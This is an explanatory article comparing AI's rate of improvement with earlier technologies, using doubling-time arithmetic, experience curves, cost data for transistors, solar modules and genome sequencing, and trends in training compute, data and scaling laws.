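# Does AI learn faster than any earlier technology? How learning speed and capability growth are measured

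## What "AI learns faster" can mean, and how a rate is computed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that normally takes human intelligence, such as translating a text or writing a program. Nearly all current systems get their abilities from data, through a process called training, and developers release new ones every few months. Executives, officials and scholars often say that AI learns, or improves, faster than any earlier technology, but they mean different things by it. Some count new products, some track the price of using a system, and some measure the length of the tasks it can finish. A finding about one of these does not settle whether the claim is true for the others.

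### How people have put the claim

On 14 April 2023, All-In (2023), a podcast by four technology investors, released an episode that discussed at length AutoGPT, a two-week-old program that let a chatbot write its own next instruction. One of the hosts said that six months of a technology that compounds every 48 or 72 hours is "like 10 to 12 years in other technology solutions". People attribute the line to Chamath Palihapitiya, and he may well have said it, but the transcript of the episode, *E124*, does not label its speakers, and the passage follows directly from what seem to be another host's words.

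The speaker, whoever he was, was counting releases. Earlier in the conversation, a host had compared the pace of AI news with that of the iPhone, where buyers waited a year between the first model and the second. The arithmetic doesn't work if each AI release counts as a step as large as one iPhone generation. Six months contain between 61 and 91 intervals of two or three days, so half a year of AI would equal 61 to 91 years of iPhones. To get 10 to 12 years instead, the "other" technologies would need a new version every six to ten weeks. Releases also compound only if each one multiplies what the previous one could do, and a hobbyist's project on a code-sharing site mostly adds one more product.

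In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) describe AI's growth as "far exceeding the pace of traditional technological advancement". They compare it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. AI systems, they write, become over three times more capable each year. They base this on data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by the time a human professional needs for them. At an 80% success rate, that length doubled every 6.8 months between February 2019 and November 2025. "Three times more capable" therefore means that a system can finish, four times out of five, tasks that take a professional about three times as long as the year before. Capability has no natural unit, so whether this amounts to three times the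 capability depends on how capability is defined. O'Neill and colleagues add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks, but they still extrapolate it to systems 1,000 times as capable within six years.

Sam Altman (2025), the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations*, a post of 9 February, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He called this "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, which he put at a doubling every 18 months. His example is the price per token (a word or a fragment of one, the unit in which companies bill for use), which fell about 150-fold between the model GPT-4 in early 2023 and its successor GPT-4o in mid-2024. A 150-fold fall over roughly 16 months is equivalent to more than 40-fold a year, much steeper than the tenfold rate he states. The example also compares two different products, so it illustrates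 the falling cost of "a given level of AI" only if GPT-4o was at least as good as GPT-4.

A speaker can also leave out the measure. In a 2025 speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called AI "the fastest-moving technology in human history" (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*). Nobody can check that claim without knowing which measure of speed is meant.

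### Four quantities under one word

A model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a program gives the model an example, such as a sentence with the next word missing, compares the model's output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this on an enormous body of text. This is learning in the ordinary sense of acquiring a skill from experience. Its speed can be measured by how much experience the learner needs to reach a given level of skill, which researchers call sample efficiency.

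In this sense, the claim that AI learns faster than any earlier technology compares it with very little, because almost no earlier technology learns. Solar panels and steam engines, for example, do not. The more interesting comparison is with people and other animals, and it needs different evidence. Developers normally stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it, so it does not go on learning from its work as an employee would. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, counts continuous learning among the advances still needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can).

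Most people who say that AI is learning fast mean that this year's models beat last year's. They show this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which anyone can score a system, and they usually compare only frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test framework covering ten cognitive domains on which GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. These scores belong to two separate models that OpenAI built, not to one system that kept learning. Each model learned during its own training, but the gain between them came mostly from people finding better methods, gathering other data and buying more chips, much like the gain from one jet engine to its successor.

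Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that within four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He heads one of those companies, Anthropic. If he is right, models now do a good part of the work of building their successors. In a June 2025 post, Altman called such help a "larval version" of self-improvement and said it differs from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, but the share of the work that models do may be new. This makes little difference to a measured rate, because a series of benchmark scores records how much better the new model is, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

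Economists use "learning curve" to describe how the cost of making a product falls as a firm or industry makes more of it. The learners are workers, managers and suppliers, and the curve plots cost against cumulative production.

People also call a technology fast when its use spreads quickly. Guterres was talking about use when he said in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, a July 2026 speech in Geneva, that AI "is being deployed faster than anyone" can keep up with. The podcast hosts in All-In were impressed by another sign of spreading use, that 45,000 users of a code-sharing site had starred AutoGPT within two weeks. Adoption depends on price, publicity and whether people already own the device they need, and a product can spread fast while hardly improving.

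A few well-known statements fall outside all of this. One is Hassabis's remark that AGI will be ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which gave The Decoder its headline and which he repeated in a conversation hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The remark is a forecast of economic effects, and there is no data series yet to check it against.

### From a series of measurements to a rate

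Suppose a quantity starts at Q₀ and grows by the same fraction g every year. After t years it stands at

Q(t) = Q₀ × (1 + g)^t

It has doubled when (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking natural logarithms on both sides gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Conversely, a quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. Three conversions show how much rates that all sound fast can differ.

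- **19% a year.** Two years give 1.19 × 1.19 = 1.416, and two more give 1.416 × 1.416 = 2.005. The quantity doubles in about four years.
- **A doubling every two years**, the usual statement of Moore's law. One year is half a doubling, and the square root of 2 is 1.41, so growth is 41% a year.
- **A doubling every 3.6 months.** A year holds 12/3.6 = 3.33 doublings. Three of them make 8, the remaining third of a doubling is a factor of 1.26, and 8 × 1.26 is about 10. Altman's tenfold yearly fall in price is therefore a halving every 3.6 months.

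Over ten years, these rates multiply a quantity by about 6, by 32 and by ten billion. A price that falls 19% a year keeps 81% of its value each year and halves in 3.3 years, which is less time than a quantity growing 19% a year takes to double.

Real data never grow at a perfectly constant rate, so the rate must be estimated. O'Neill and colleagues use the standard method. They take the logarithm of each measurement, which turns constant growth into a straight line, fit that line by ordinary least squares, and divide ln 2 by its slope to get the doubling time. These are some of the doubling times they report, with the yearly factor calculated with the formula above. "Training compute" is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark.

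| Series | Doubling time (months) | Factor per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model scoring above 60% on MMLU (halving) | 3.3 | 12.4 | Size needed for a fixed result |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5.3 | 4.8 | An input |
| Task length at 80% success | 6.8 | 3.4 | Performance |
| Nvidia computing power installed worldwide | 9.8 | 2.3 | Stock of equipment |
| Private investment in generative AI | 11.3 | 2.1 | Money |
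| Energy efficiency of leading AI hardware | 22.7 | 1.44 | Performance of chips |
| *Moore's law, for comparison* | *24* | *1.41* | *Transistors per chip* |
| AI patents granted | 30.4 | 1.3 | Documents |
| New industrial robots in China | 37.0 | 1.25 | Machines installed |

Much of the list has little to do with how good the technology is. The entry most similar to Moore's law is the energy efficiency of hardware, which improves at about the same rate. The 95% confidence interval for its doubling time is 18.6 to 29.2 months, which includes the 24 months of Moore's law. Three of the twelve series that O'Neill and colleagues chose to show are slower than Moore's law.

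From a database of 298 variables, they kept 158 fits in which steady growth explained at least half of the variation and the confidence interval was reasonably narrow. They dropped Epoch AI's less certain data and then picked twelve as representative. Because this selection removes variables that stagnated or moved erratically, it gives a fair sample of how fast the variables that grew steadily did so, but it doesn't support conclusions about AI as a whole.

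The table is also enough to refute the podcast remark, if "other technology solutions" means computing. Ten to twelve years of Moore's law amount to five or six doublings. For AI to match that in six months, something in it would have had to double about once a month, but the fastest series here takes more than three months to double.

The experience curve, also known as Wright's law, has no clock in it:

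cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−b)

A is the cost of the first unit, and b describes how steeply cost declines. Each time cumulative production doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b), so it falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), however long the doubling takes. With b = 0.32, cost falls 20% per doubling.

Converting the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production into a yearly rate requires knowing how fast production grows. Take two industries in which cost falls 20% per doubling. If cumulative production doubles every year in the first, its cost falls 20% a year. If it doubles every five years in the second, cost falls only about 4% a year, even though both industries learn the same amount from each doubling. Many technologies that seem to learn fast may therefore just be ones whose production is growing fast. For AI, it is also unclear what to count as production. Solar panel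 production is measured in watts of capacity, but AI production could be measured in models trained or tokens generated, and each would give a different curve.

### What a fair test needs

Comparing AI's rate of progress with that of an earlier technology requires measuring the same kind of quantity for both. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) compares training compute, which doubled every six months over the preceding decade, with Moore's law, which has a doubling time of two years, and explains the gap in a footnote. Doubling every six months gives a 16-fold increase in two years. Better chips account for a factor of 2, so the other factor of 8 has to come from spending, which almost tripled every year. This means that three of the four doublings came from larger budgets rather than better technology.

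The apparent rate of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. A percentage score cannot keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. A score of 57% cannot double even once, however much later models improve. Altman holds, in the same post as the claim about prices, that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If so, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and resources that double at regular intervals produce exponential growth on a chart of compute but steady growth on a chart of ability.

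Quality has to stay fixed while cost or size changes. A watt of solar capacity is nearly the same good from one year to the next, but a given level of AI has to be defined by a benchmark. A cheap new model can match an old one on that benchmark and still be worse at other work. The MMLU series in the table holds the score constant, but it has only five data points.

Those five points span two years, from April 2022 to April 2024, while Korinek notes that Moore's law has held approximately for more than half a century. A rate from a short, favorable period should be compared with the older technology's best short period, or both rates should be calculated over the full records. A tenfold yearly fall in price may be real for two or three years, but nobody has seen one last for fifty.

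Finally, testing a claim about "any earlier technology" requires a list of technologies to compare with AI. The only measured rival named in the statements above is Moore's law, and they disagree on its speed. Altman's doubling time of 18 months gives a factor of about 100 in a decade, while the two years used by Korinek and by O'Neill and colleagues gives a factor of 32. Showing that AI outpaces Moore's law at either speed would not show that it outpaces genome sequencing, solar panels or any other technology. The list also needs a rule for what to include, such as every technology with a published record of cost or performance over some minimum number of years. Whoever draws up the list should settle this rule before looking at the rates.

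## How fast earlier technologies improved

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used a fixed rule to compile the nearest thing to a complete list of technologies. They sorted about 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to mid-2015 into domains, which are sets of inventions that do the same job with the same body of knowledge. Each domain is the overlap between a US patent class and an international one. For example, more than 20,000 patents belong to both the US and international classes for internal-combustion engines. Singh and colleagues discarded overlaps smaller than chance would produce, assigned each patent to only one domain, and kept every domain with at least 100 patents. This left 1,757 domains containing 97% of the patents.

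### Predicted rates for 1,757 domains

Nobody has measured how fast most of these domains improve. Candles have no published data on performance over time, and Singh and colleagues note that even software, a far larger field, has almost none. They therefore predicted the rates from how patents cite one another.

Patents form a network in which each citation links a newer patent to an older one. A patent is central if many of the paths through this network pass through it. Because citation habits vary between fields and decades, Singh and colleagues compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 shuffled networks, where it kept the number and age of its citations but was linked to different patents. They ranked the results from 0 to 1 among patents of the same year and averaged the ranks within each technology domain. They then fitted a line relating average rank to the logarithm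 of the improvement rate for 30 technologies whose performance researchers had measured, and used this line to predict the rate of every domain. A rise of 0.1 in average rank multiplies the predicted rate by almost 1.9.

Central domains may improve faster because they can use more advances from elsewhere. In earlier work on the same 30 technologies, Triulzi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between a closely related measure and the logarithm of the improvement rate. This correlation is high, but it leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, so the prediction for any single domain may be far off.

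The average predicted rate of improvement is 19.19% a year. More than 60% of the domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 82.7% by less than 25%. The rate is 14.0% for combustion engines, 13.3% for batteries and fuel cells, 8.8% for electric motors and 2.8% for candles. Only 201 domains improve faster than the 36.5% a year that Singh and colleagues use for integrated circuits. Mechanical skin treatment for hair and wrinkles is the slowest, at 1.9% (their conclusion gives 1.5% as the minimum, but their tables do not). Network management for client-server applications is the fastest, at 228.8%, and the top 20 domains all depend on software. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because programmers can change one part of a program without disturbing the rest. Effort seems to matter little, if the number of patents is a fair measure of it, since that number accounts for only about 2% of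 the differences in speed.

The highest percentages can be read in two ways. Singh and colleagues define the rate as the exponent k in a formula for continuous growth, Q = Q₀e^(kt), but write it as a percentage per year. The difference hardly matters for the average, because an exponent of 0.19 means growth of 21% a year rather than 19%. But an exponent of 2.288 means a factor of 9.9 a year, while growth of 228.8% means a factor of 3.3. On the first reading, network software would improve about ten-billion-fold in a decade, which is hard to believe. Even the second gives a factor of more than 100,000. The highest rates are a poor benchmark for AI, because there are hardly any measured software series to check them against. The middle of the list is much safer to use, because its distribution resembles the one other researchers found by recording actual costs.

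Nearly all the patents also predate the current generation of AI models, so AI's own progress is largely missing from the list.

### Measured costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assembled yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, mostly from a database built by Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute. They used whatever data they could find, and nearly two-thirds of the series are for chemicals, many of them from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. They also report exponents. The table converts some of these into ordinary yearly changes, and its last column gives the factor by which a fixed sum's purchasing power grows each year.

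| Technology | Years of data | Yearly change in cost | Improvement factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 2.3 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 1.8 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 1.65 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | −36% | 1.6 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −30% | 1.4 |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | −11% | 1.13 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 1.11 |
| Danish wind turbines | 20 | −4% | 1.04 |
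| US milk | 79 | −2% | 1.02 |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1% | 0.99 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | 0.88 |

Across the 66 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, the cost of the median technology fell about 6% a year. Five improved very fast, and four of those are electronic hardware. Laser diodes, the slowest of the five, still improved much faster than the next technology, polyester fibre. For 13 technologies, Farmer and Lafond could not rule out that there was no improvement.

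Unit cost is a crude measure of progress because it misses changes in quality. A modern transistor is different from one made in the 1960s, and television sets became much better at a given price, but the cost data don't show this. The table therefore understates progress for some products. Farmer and Lafond write that correcting all the series for quality would take too much work, and that dropping every questionable one would leave little data.

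Transistors have the most impressive long record. Their cost halved about every 17 months, faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law, and fell roughly a hundred-million-fold over the 38 years of data. The economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of computing back to clerks who calculated by hand. In work from 2007, he found that computing had improved more than a trillionfold since the era of hand calculation, with a break in the trend around the Second World War. Farmer and Lafond cite his work as evidence that progress over such long spans was faster than exponential, meaning that the yearly rate of improvement itself rose. They conclude that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

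Solar modules are the usual example of a fast-improving technology outside electronics. In 2013 dollars, a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall of about 2,330-fold in 57 years. The cost fell by about 13% a year over the whole period and 10% a year from 1980 onwards. The cost of a transistor fell by a similar factor in about 16 years.

Energy also offers the clearest cases of no progress. Adjusted for inflation, coal now costs about what it did in 1890, although its price has fluctuated by a factor of about three. Electricity from US nuclear plants generally became two or three times as expensive over the period that Farmer and Lafond plot, and the 20-year series in the table rises faster than that. For decades, experts also underestimated US nuclear costs by a factor of about three. Part of the increase paid for safety requirements added over the years, which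 made the plants a somewhat different product. Even so, solar panels and nuclear reactors were both new, science-based technologies in 1960, and only solar panels have become cheaper since.

### Genome sequencing

Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its chemical building blocks, called bases. A human genome has about three billion of them. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. Its data run from September 2001 to May 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. Over that period, the cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $95 million to about $500.

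The cost fell about 190,000-fold in 20.7 years. The natural logarithm of 190,000 is 12.15, and dividing that by 20.7 gives 0.587, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8 a year. On average, the cost halved every 14 months. But progress was very uneven, as splitting the series at the start of 2007 and the start of 2013 shows. The costs here are rounded.

| Period | Cost per genome | Total fall | Factor per year |
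|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 to early 2007 | $95 million to $10 million | 9.5-fold | 1.5 |
| Early 2007 to early 2013 | $10 million to $5,700 | 1,750-fold | 3.5 |
| Early 2013 to May 2022 | $5,700 to $500 | 11-fold | 1.3 |
| *Whole series* | *$95 million to $500* | *190,000-fold* | *1.8* |

Sequencing's reputation for rapid improvement comes from the six years in the middle. In the first period it improved only slightly faster than Moore's law (a factor of 1.41 a year), and since 2013 it has improved more slowly than that. Farmer and Lafond's 13 yearly figures are just as uneven, with yearly changes typically differing from the average by about as much as the average itself.

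The burst came from laboratories buying a new kind of machine rather than getting better at the old method. Until October 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, which makes copies of a stretch of DNA that end at different bases, then sorts them by length in thin tubes. It read 500 to 600 bases at a time. From January 2008, NHGRI's figures are for second-generation machines, which read huge numbers of much shorter pieces in parallel. The cost of sequencing a genome fell about twentyfold between October 2007 and October 2008.

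The later Illumina machines read DNA in shorter pieces than Sanger machines do. Short pieces are harder to put in order, so a laboratory has to read each part of the genome more often. NHGRI assumes that Sanger machines must cover the genome 6 times and Illumina machines 30 times. One genome therefore takes 18 billion bases of raw sequence with the old method and 90 billion with the new one. Because the new method needs five times as many bases, the cost per base fell by a factor five times as large as the cost per genome did across this switch.

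Some of the drop, however, may come from pricing an easier job. NHGRI's figures since 2008 are for re-sequencing, where the laboratory can match its short pieces against a human genome that has already been assembled. Without such a reference, it would need even more coverage. NHGRI counts labour, chemicals and machines (with their cost spread over three years), but leaves out quality control, the development of better methods, and most of the computing needed to assemble and interpret a genome. It warns that institutions and companies count these costs in different ways, so a company's advertised price for a genome does not belong on the same curve. These problems make the exact rate less certain than the calculation implies, but they don't come close to explaining a 1,750-fold fall.

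*The real cost of sequencing* describes long trends such as Moore's law as several stacked S-curves. A single technique improves slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it approaches its limits, and the overall trend continues if another technique takes over in time. In this account, the years after 2007 were the steep part of one S-curve. Someone who extended the trend from those years alone to 2022 would have predicted that sequencing a genome would cost about five cents.

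Sometimes a technology stops improving and no successor arrives, as happened with aircraft speed. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had an airspeed of about 50 km/h. In 1976 a Lockheed SR-71 reached about 3,530 km/h, which is still the official record for a jet. Top speed grew about 6% a year for those 73 years and has not grown in the 50 years since. Passengers fly about as fast as they did around 1960, apart from the few who took the supersonic Concorde before its retirement in 2003. Singh and colleagues hold that flattening usually affects single components or firms, while the technology as a whole keeps improving exponentially. Aircraft speed is a counterexample, unless one switches to a measure that did keep improving, such as fuel per passenger. But almost any technology can be made to fit an exponential curve if the measure can be changed after the fact.

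### Does time or production predict cost better?

All the rates so far measure change over time. According to Wright's law, a technology gets cheaper because people make more of it, so the law ties cost to cumulative production instead. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared how well these two approaches and four other formulas forecast the progress of 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each.

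Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past year, such as 1985, forecast the costs of later years, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year and every technology. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law (here meaning that costs fall by a constant percentage each year) close behind. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance. A formula that used only each year's production, and so reflected the advantages of large factories, did worse for the near future. Nordhaus's formula, which combines time with cumulative production, fitted past costs well but gave such erratic forecasts that they dropped it from the comparison.

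Moore's and Wright's laws perform so similarly because production tends to grow exponentially. Suppose cost falls exponentially at a rate of m per year while cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate of g. Each doubling of production then takes the same amount of time, and cost falls by the same percentage during each doubling. Both laws therefore hold, with Wright's exponent b equal to m/g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues confirmed it by estimating m, g and b separately for each technology and finding that b was close to m/g for almost all of them.

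For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate m, the annual rate of cost decline, at 0.121 and g, the annual growth rate of production, at 0.318. Dividing m by g gives 0.38, the same value they get by fitting Wright's law directly. At that value, cost falls 23% with every doubling of cumulative production. Because production grows at a rate that doubles it every 2.2 years, forecasts based on time and forecasts based on cumulative production give the same result.

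Ups and downs in production do little to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. Wright's law implies that costs should not fall in a year when factories stand still, but it depends on cumulative production, a running total that smooths out fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues calculate that if yearly production grows about 10% a year, the growth rate of the total fluctuates less than a quarter as much as that of yearly production. In their test on 51 technologies, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, even though its forecasts used the actual production of future years, which no real forecaster would know.

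Forecasting is therefore a weak test of whether production causes costs to fall. Falling costs may also cause production to rise, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The Second World War is a better test because governments raised arms production for reasons that had little to do with price. Singh and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Lafond and others of military products from the war found that accumulated production and a general trend over time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

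If Wright's law is causal, Lafond and colleagues' estimates allow a rough calculation of how much faster a technology's costs fall when production grows quickly. Cumulative production of transistors grew with an exponent of 0.582, much faster than that of solar modules. If solar production had grown at that rate, and costs had still fallen 23% with each doubling, modules would have become about 20% cheaper each year instead of 11%. Transistors became 39% cheaper each year. On this reckoning, faster production growth accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between the two technologies' exponents of cost decline. The rest comes from the larger fall in transistor costs with each doubling of production, 44% rather than 23%.

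### How far off the forecasts were

Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors grow steadily with the number of years ahead. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The typical error was thus a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21 years, and actual costs could fall outside these ranges.

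Farmer and Lafond explain such errors with a model in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up over time. If the forecaster has data on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is the size of a typical shock. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five past changes and a forecast of ten years, the terms are 10K² and 20K², so two-thirds of the expected squared error comes from estimating the trend on too little data.

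Technologies that improve faster are also harder to forecast, because K rises with the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond's fitted relationship gives a K of about 0.10 for a technology with an exponent of 0.10, like solar, and about 0.40 for one with an exponent of 0.50, like transistors. For the same ten-year forecast, the formula then gives a typical error of a factor of 1.7 for the slower technology and almost 9 for the faster one. The squared errors that Farmer and Lafond observed were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years. There is also some evidence that progress was slightly slower than predicted in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead.

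This is a serious problem for AI forecasts, which usually rest on a few years of very fast progress. Even if AI follows the same pattern as the technologies in these data, such a forecast could easily be off by a factor of ten within a decade.

### The bar for AI

How fast AI must improve to set a record depends on how long it sustains that rate. These are the fastest measured rates above for periods of different lengths.

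| Length of record | Fastest example | Improvement factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Genome sequencing, 2007–2008 | about 20 |
| 6 years | Genome sequencing, 2007–2013 | 3.5 |
| About 20 years | Genome sequencing and hard disks | 1.8 |
| Nearly 40 years | Transistors | 1.65 |

Nearly all technologies improved much more slowly than these figures, and AI would outpace most of them with a sustained 25% a year, but beating every technology here would be much harder. The tenfold yearly fall in price that Altman describes would not be a record for a single year, but it would easily be one if it lasted six years. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the length of task that AI systems complete four times out of five grew 3.4-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. That is about the same rate as sequencing's best six years, although task length and cost are different kinds of quantity. AI does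 not yet have a long enough record to compare over the longer periods. At 1.65-fold a year, transistors improved about 150-fold in their first ten years of data, then kept up that average for more than another 25 years.

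## Compute, data and better algorithms: what goes into training a model

Since 2020, the computing used to train the largest AI models has grown faster than the cost of sequencing a genome fell during its six years of fastest decline. This training compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. But compute is an input that developers can increase just by spending more, so measuring how fast the technology improved requires separating the effect of spending from the effect of better methods.

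### How much compute, money and data

The table lists Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known language models. The last column counts words or fragments of words.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 billion |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 11 billion |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 370 billion |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 trillion |
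| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 16 trillion |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 30 trillion |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

Few compute figures are public after that. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known training run. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would have brought the largest runs to more than 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either developers have done such runs without publishing the figures, or growth has slowed. There is some evidence for a slowdown. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Another such increase would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, but *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that GPT-5 broke the pattern.

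There are only guesses about the training compute of the closed models of 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post by an outside observer, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for an Anthropic model that is "probably Mythos 5". That would be 2.6 times the compute used for Grok 4 about a year earlier, an increase well below the trend. Estimates for somewhat older closed models are also weak. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "Speculative", and it inferred the figure for Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores. A figure inferred that way can't be used to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because it already assumes a relationship between the two.

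Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. According to the *Trends in AI* dashboard, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. If five times the compute costs 3.5 times as much, a dollar buys 1.43 times as much compute as the year before, close to the dashboard's separate figure for AI chips (1.49 times a year since 2023). Because growth factors multiply, spending's share of the growth is the ratio of the logarithms, ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 0.78, or about 78%. Cheaper computing accounts for the rest. In Korinek's older figures, the split was almost the same, with bigger budgets accounting for three of every four doublings.

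The share may be smaller than that. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows training compute growing 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Together these figures imply that spending accounts for 59% of the growth in compute, although they cover different years and different models. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, and gets the same figure whether it assumes that xAI rented the chips or that it bought them and paid for the electricity.

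The growth in training compute can also be divided by what physically changed. Among frontier models since about 2018, Epoch AI finds that the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of a run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Only the increase in chip speed is plainly technical progress, and it exactly matched Moore's law. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a run that takes too long produces a worse model than rivals get by starting later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs and thinks that growth in compute could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

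Training data for language models grows 3.7-fold a year. The largest datasets hold tens of trillions of words, and the largest public collections of text are only about ten times bigger. At the current rate, datasets would grow tenfold in 21 months. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) projects that developers will have used the whole effective stock of public human text by about 2028, in training runs of around 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and compute growing 5-fold a year from Grok 4 would also reach that level in the first half of 2028. Growth could continue after that, because developers can also train on text that other models wrote.

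### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its data. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give a typical form:

error = E + G/P^γ + B/D^β

P is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from training it on too little data. Researchers fit the constants G, B, γ and β to the results of many training runs. Training compute is roughly proportional to P × D.

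The error here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. An error of 2.9 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.9), or about 1 in 18.

Now take a model with an error of 2.9 and multiply its training compute by ten. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a floor of 1.9 and find that the rest of the error shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093. Suppose that the size term and the data term start at 0.5 each. The best use of the extra compute is usually to grow the model and the data equally, so each becomes √10 = 3.16 times as large. In that case γ and β are each twice the exponent for compute, or 0.186, and 3.16^0.186 = 1.24. Each term therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.404:

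1.9 + 0.404 + 0.404 = 2.71

Ten times the compute has reduced the error by less than 7% and raised the typical probability the model gives the right word from 1 in 18 to 1 in 15. Halving the part of the error that more compute can remove would take about 1,700 times the compute, or more than four and a half years of growth at 5-fold a year.

These numbers depend heavily on the exponent, which varies with the task, the model and the data. Douglas and Verstyuk give a range of 0.05 to 0.15 from earlier studies. Halving the error above the floor takes 100 times as much compute at 0.15, and a million times as much at 0.05.

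The formula also shows how running out of text would limit improvement. If the data stayed fixed and all the extra compute went into a larger model, only the size term would shrink. A hundredfold increase in compute would then reduce the error to 2.61 instead of 2.55, and no amount of compute could get it below 2.4.

A small fall in error doesn't necessarily mean a small gain in ability, since a model that predicts slightly better may be able to finish a proof that it used to get wrong. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that exponential growth in inputs could bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or anything in between, and that nobody can say for certain which. Altman's view that intelligence is the logarithm of resources would mean linear growth. The scaling law can't settle this, because it predicts error rather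 than capabilities.

### Reaching an old result with less compute

Better methods can reduce the compute needed to reach a given result. Researchers measure this by holding the result fixed and tracking how much less compute it takes over the years. Hernandez and Brown, then both at OpenAI, did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020).

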